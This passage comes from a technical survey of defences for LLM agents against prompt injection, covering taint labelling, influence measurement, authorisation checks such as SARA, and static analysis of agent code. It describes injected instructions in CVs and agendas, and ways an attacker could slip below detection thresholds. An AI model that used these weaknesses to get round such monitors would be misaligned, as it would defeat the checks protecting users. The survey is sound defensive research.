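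The rule over-taints a lot of data. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) examined 353 pairs of a model input and a sensitive operation later in the program, and data passed from one to the other in only 110 of them. Much of the over-tainting may come from the program around the model, because when Xu and colleagues looked at the model call alone, only 12 to 14% of inputs had no visible effect on the output. Those were inputs a programmer had put into a prompt, though. An agent's context also holds pages and files from earlier steps, so more of it is probably irrelevant to any given action.

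The alternative is to label the output only with the inputs that seem to have influenced it. In *RTBAS* (2025), a second model or a small trained network picks out the parts of the context that matter for the next action. If it misses a relevant email from a stranger, the action loses its U label and the policy may allow the action.

Costa and colleagues describe a safer version by Siddiqui and colleagues, which has the model write its answer again using only the selected messages. If the bank statement isn't in the new context, it can't directly affect the new answer, even if the selection was a mistake. The statement could still have affected which messages were selected, but this gives an outsider much less control than writing directly into the context.

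### Measuring influence inside the model

Newer methods measure influence from the model's internal calculations. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) slightly changes the vectors that represent a passage and measures how much the probabilities of the model's next words shift. In the paper's example, a hiring agent recommends a candidate because of an instruction in the candidate's CV. The instruction scores 82 bits, compared with 27 for the employer's criteria and 16 for the rest of the context. A policy could intervene when an untrusted passage scores too high.

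GIF found nearly all the harmful flows in its tests, but its mathematical guarantee covers only small changes to a passage. Xu and colleagues show why this matters. If the model gives its chosen word a probability of p, then the sensitivity of that word's log-probability to a passage has an upper limit:

sensitivity ≤ √2 × (1 − p) × J

J measures how strongly the passage affects the model's raw scores, before the model converts them to probabilities. As p approaches 1, the limit falls towards zero, even if the passage decided the answer. If an agenda makes an agent certain that it should move a meeting, a slight change in the agenda's vectors would hardly affect the agent, even though a different agenda would have led to a different action.

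Sightline, the system that Xu and colleagues built, uses attention instead. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier word when it writes the next one. A model can read a passage without using it, so Sightline learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate use. It then sets a threshold from cases where the input really did affect the output, taking one case from each of n software projects. To miss at most 1% of such cases, it uses the k-th lowest score among them, where:

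k = 0.01 × (n + 1), rounded down

With 1,000 projects, k is 10, so Sightline ignores any input that scores below the tenth-lowest known case. On four open models, this cutoff removed 44 to 66% of the unnecessary labels and missed about 1% of the real influences. In a test with an agent, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the integrity policy.

The 1% figure is an average for new cases that resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker can look for text that falls below it. Even without an attacker, the misses add up. If an agent's work involves 100 independent influences, the chance of missing at least one is:

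1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

That may be acceptable when the agent is renaming files, since the user can undo the change. For a payment or a permanent deletion, labeling the whole context is still safer.

### What suggested an action and what authorises it

Even a perfect measure of influence wouldn't show whether an action was legitimate. When the user asks the agent to move Thursday's meeting to the time in the agenda file, the agenda is supposed to influence the action. NeuroTaint would correctly report the connection, but someone would still have to decide whether the user had authorised the change.

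*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) treats these as separate questions. Its system, SARA, first turns the user's request into a list of permitted effects. A separate model then reads each tool result on its own and records any action the text suggests, including the specific arguments. Once a tool result has suggested an action, SARA checks every later action with real side effects:

- Is the action within the user's request?
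- Did the information it depends on come from earlier steps that SARA allowed?
- Does each argument have support from the user, from those steps or from a safe default?

SARA would allow the agenda's new time because the user asked for it. If the agenda also included an instruction to invite someone new, SARA would block the invitation because the user never requested it. Looking up the person's address in a directory wouldn't change this, because SARA records that the address first appeared in an outsider's suggestion, and finding it again elsewhere doesn't authorise the agent to use it. Without this rule, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 0.06% to 0.65%.

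| Model and benchmark | Successful attacks: no defence | SARA | CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed: no defence | SARA | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, AgentDojo | 15.79% | 0.06% | 0.11% | 72.5% | 66.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, AgentDyn | 16.07% | 0.17% | 0.12% | 65.0% | 56.0% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 33.28% | 0.62% | 0.28% | 87.7% | 81.2% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 30.91% | 0.63% | 0.21% | 79.0% | 67.1% | 49.4% |

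SARA stopped nearly as many attacks as CaMeL and completed far more ordinary tasks, including on AgentDyn, where agents often need to follow outsiders' instructions. But the attacks used four standard wordings, and SARA relies on language models that read the attacker's text, so an attacker who studied SARA might do better. SARA also clears its records when a task ends, so if the agent saves an outsider's suggestion to memory, SARA has to recognise it again in a later task.

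### Flows that the surrounding program can follow

When the planner writes its plan as a program, the decisions that depend on untrusted data are visible in the code. *SPA* (2026) uses this to track implicit flows without guessing what happened inside a model. Each step takes the labels of its inputs and the label of the branch it is in:

ℓ(step) = ℓ(branch) ⊔ ℓ(inputs)

Suppose the plan is to delete a folder if a colleague has written in a note that the project is over. The folder's name came from the user and is trusted, but whether the deletion runs depends on the note, so the deletion gets the label U. Stored items also keep their labels from one request to the next. As with CaMeL-NOVA, the agent must be able to plan the task in advance.

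Developers can also check an agent's code before running it. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, analysed 67 agent projects and found 23,866 potentially sensitive operations, such as writing a file or running a command. The analysis tool, AgentSecGraph, found evidence that outside or agent-supplied input could reach 41% of them, and signs of a protective check, such as a list of allowed values, for 13%. These figures partly reflect what the tool can trace. It found evidence of such input reaching 84% of file writes but only 2% of browser actions.

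AgentSecGraph records where an operation's input comes from and which checks apply to it. In nine test cases, its graphs kept 91% of the relevant security information, compared with 40% for a simpler graph and 20% for a plain list of sensitive operations. These percentages measure how much information each method records, not how many vulnerabilities it finds. Of 22 sensitive behaviours that Cui reproduced, one was a confirmed vulnerability and 20 had protections or limits on their use. The tool can show a developer which file operations need a label check, but not what a model did with a particular file.

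### Images, diffuse influence and false data

Cai and colleagues excluded image-based attacks from NeuroTaint's scope. This is a serious gap for a computer-use agent that works from screenshots, because NeuroTaint's similarity test needs text to compare. Extracting the text from a screenshot wouldn't show who wrote each part.

Influence can also be too diffuse to attribute. Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses on TaintBench involved text that had become hard to recognise after repeated rewording or a delay in memory. Influence can also be split among many inputs. If an agent reads 40 reviews before choosing a hotel, removing any one probably wouldn't change the choice, so a test that removes them one at a time might find no cause, even if one person wrote half of them. Like other checks on actions, NeuroTaint misses messages that persuade the agent not to act.

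False data that looks honest is even harder to detect. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* excludes cases where the agent only relies on data from a tool. Suppose the user asks the agent to set Thursday's meeting to the time in a colleague's agenda, and that time is wrong. The agenda contains no suspicious instruction and the user requested the change, so SARA would allow it. NeuroTaint could trace the time back to the agenda, and an integrity label would show that a colleague wrote the agenda, but neither could show that the time was wrong.
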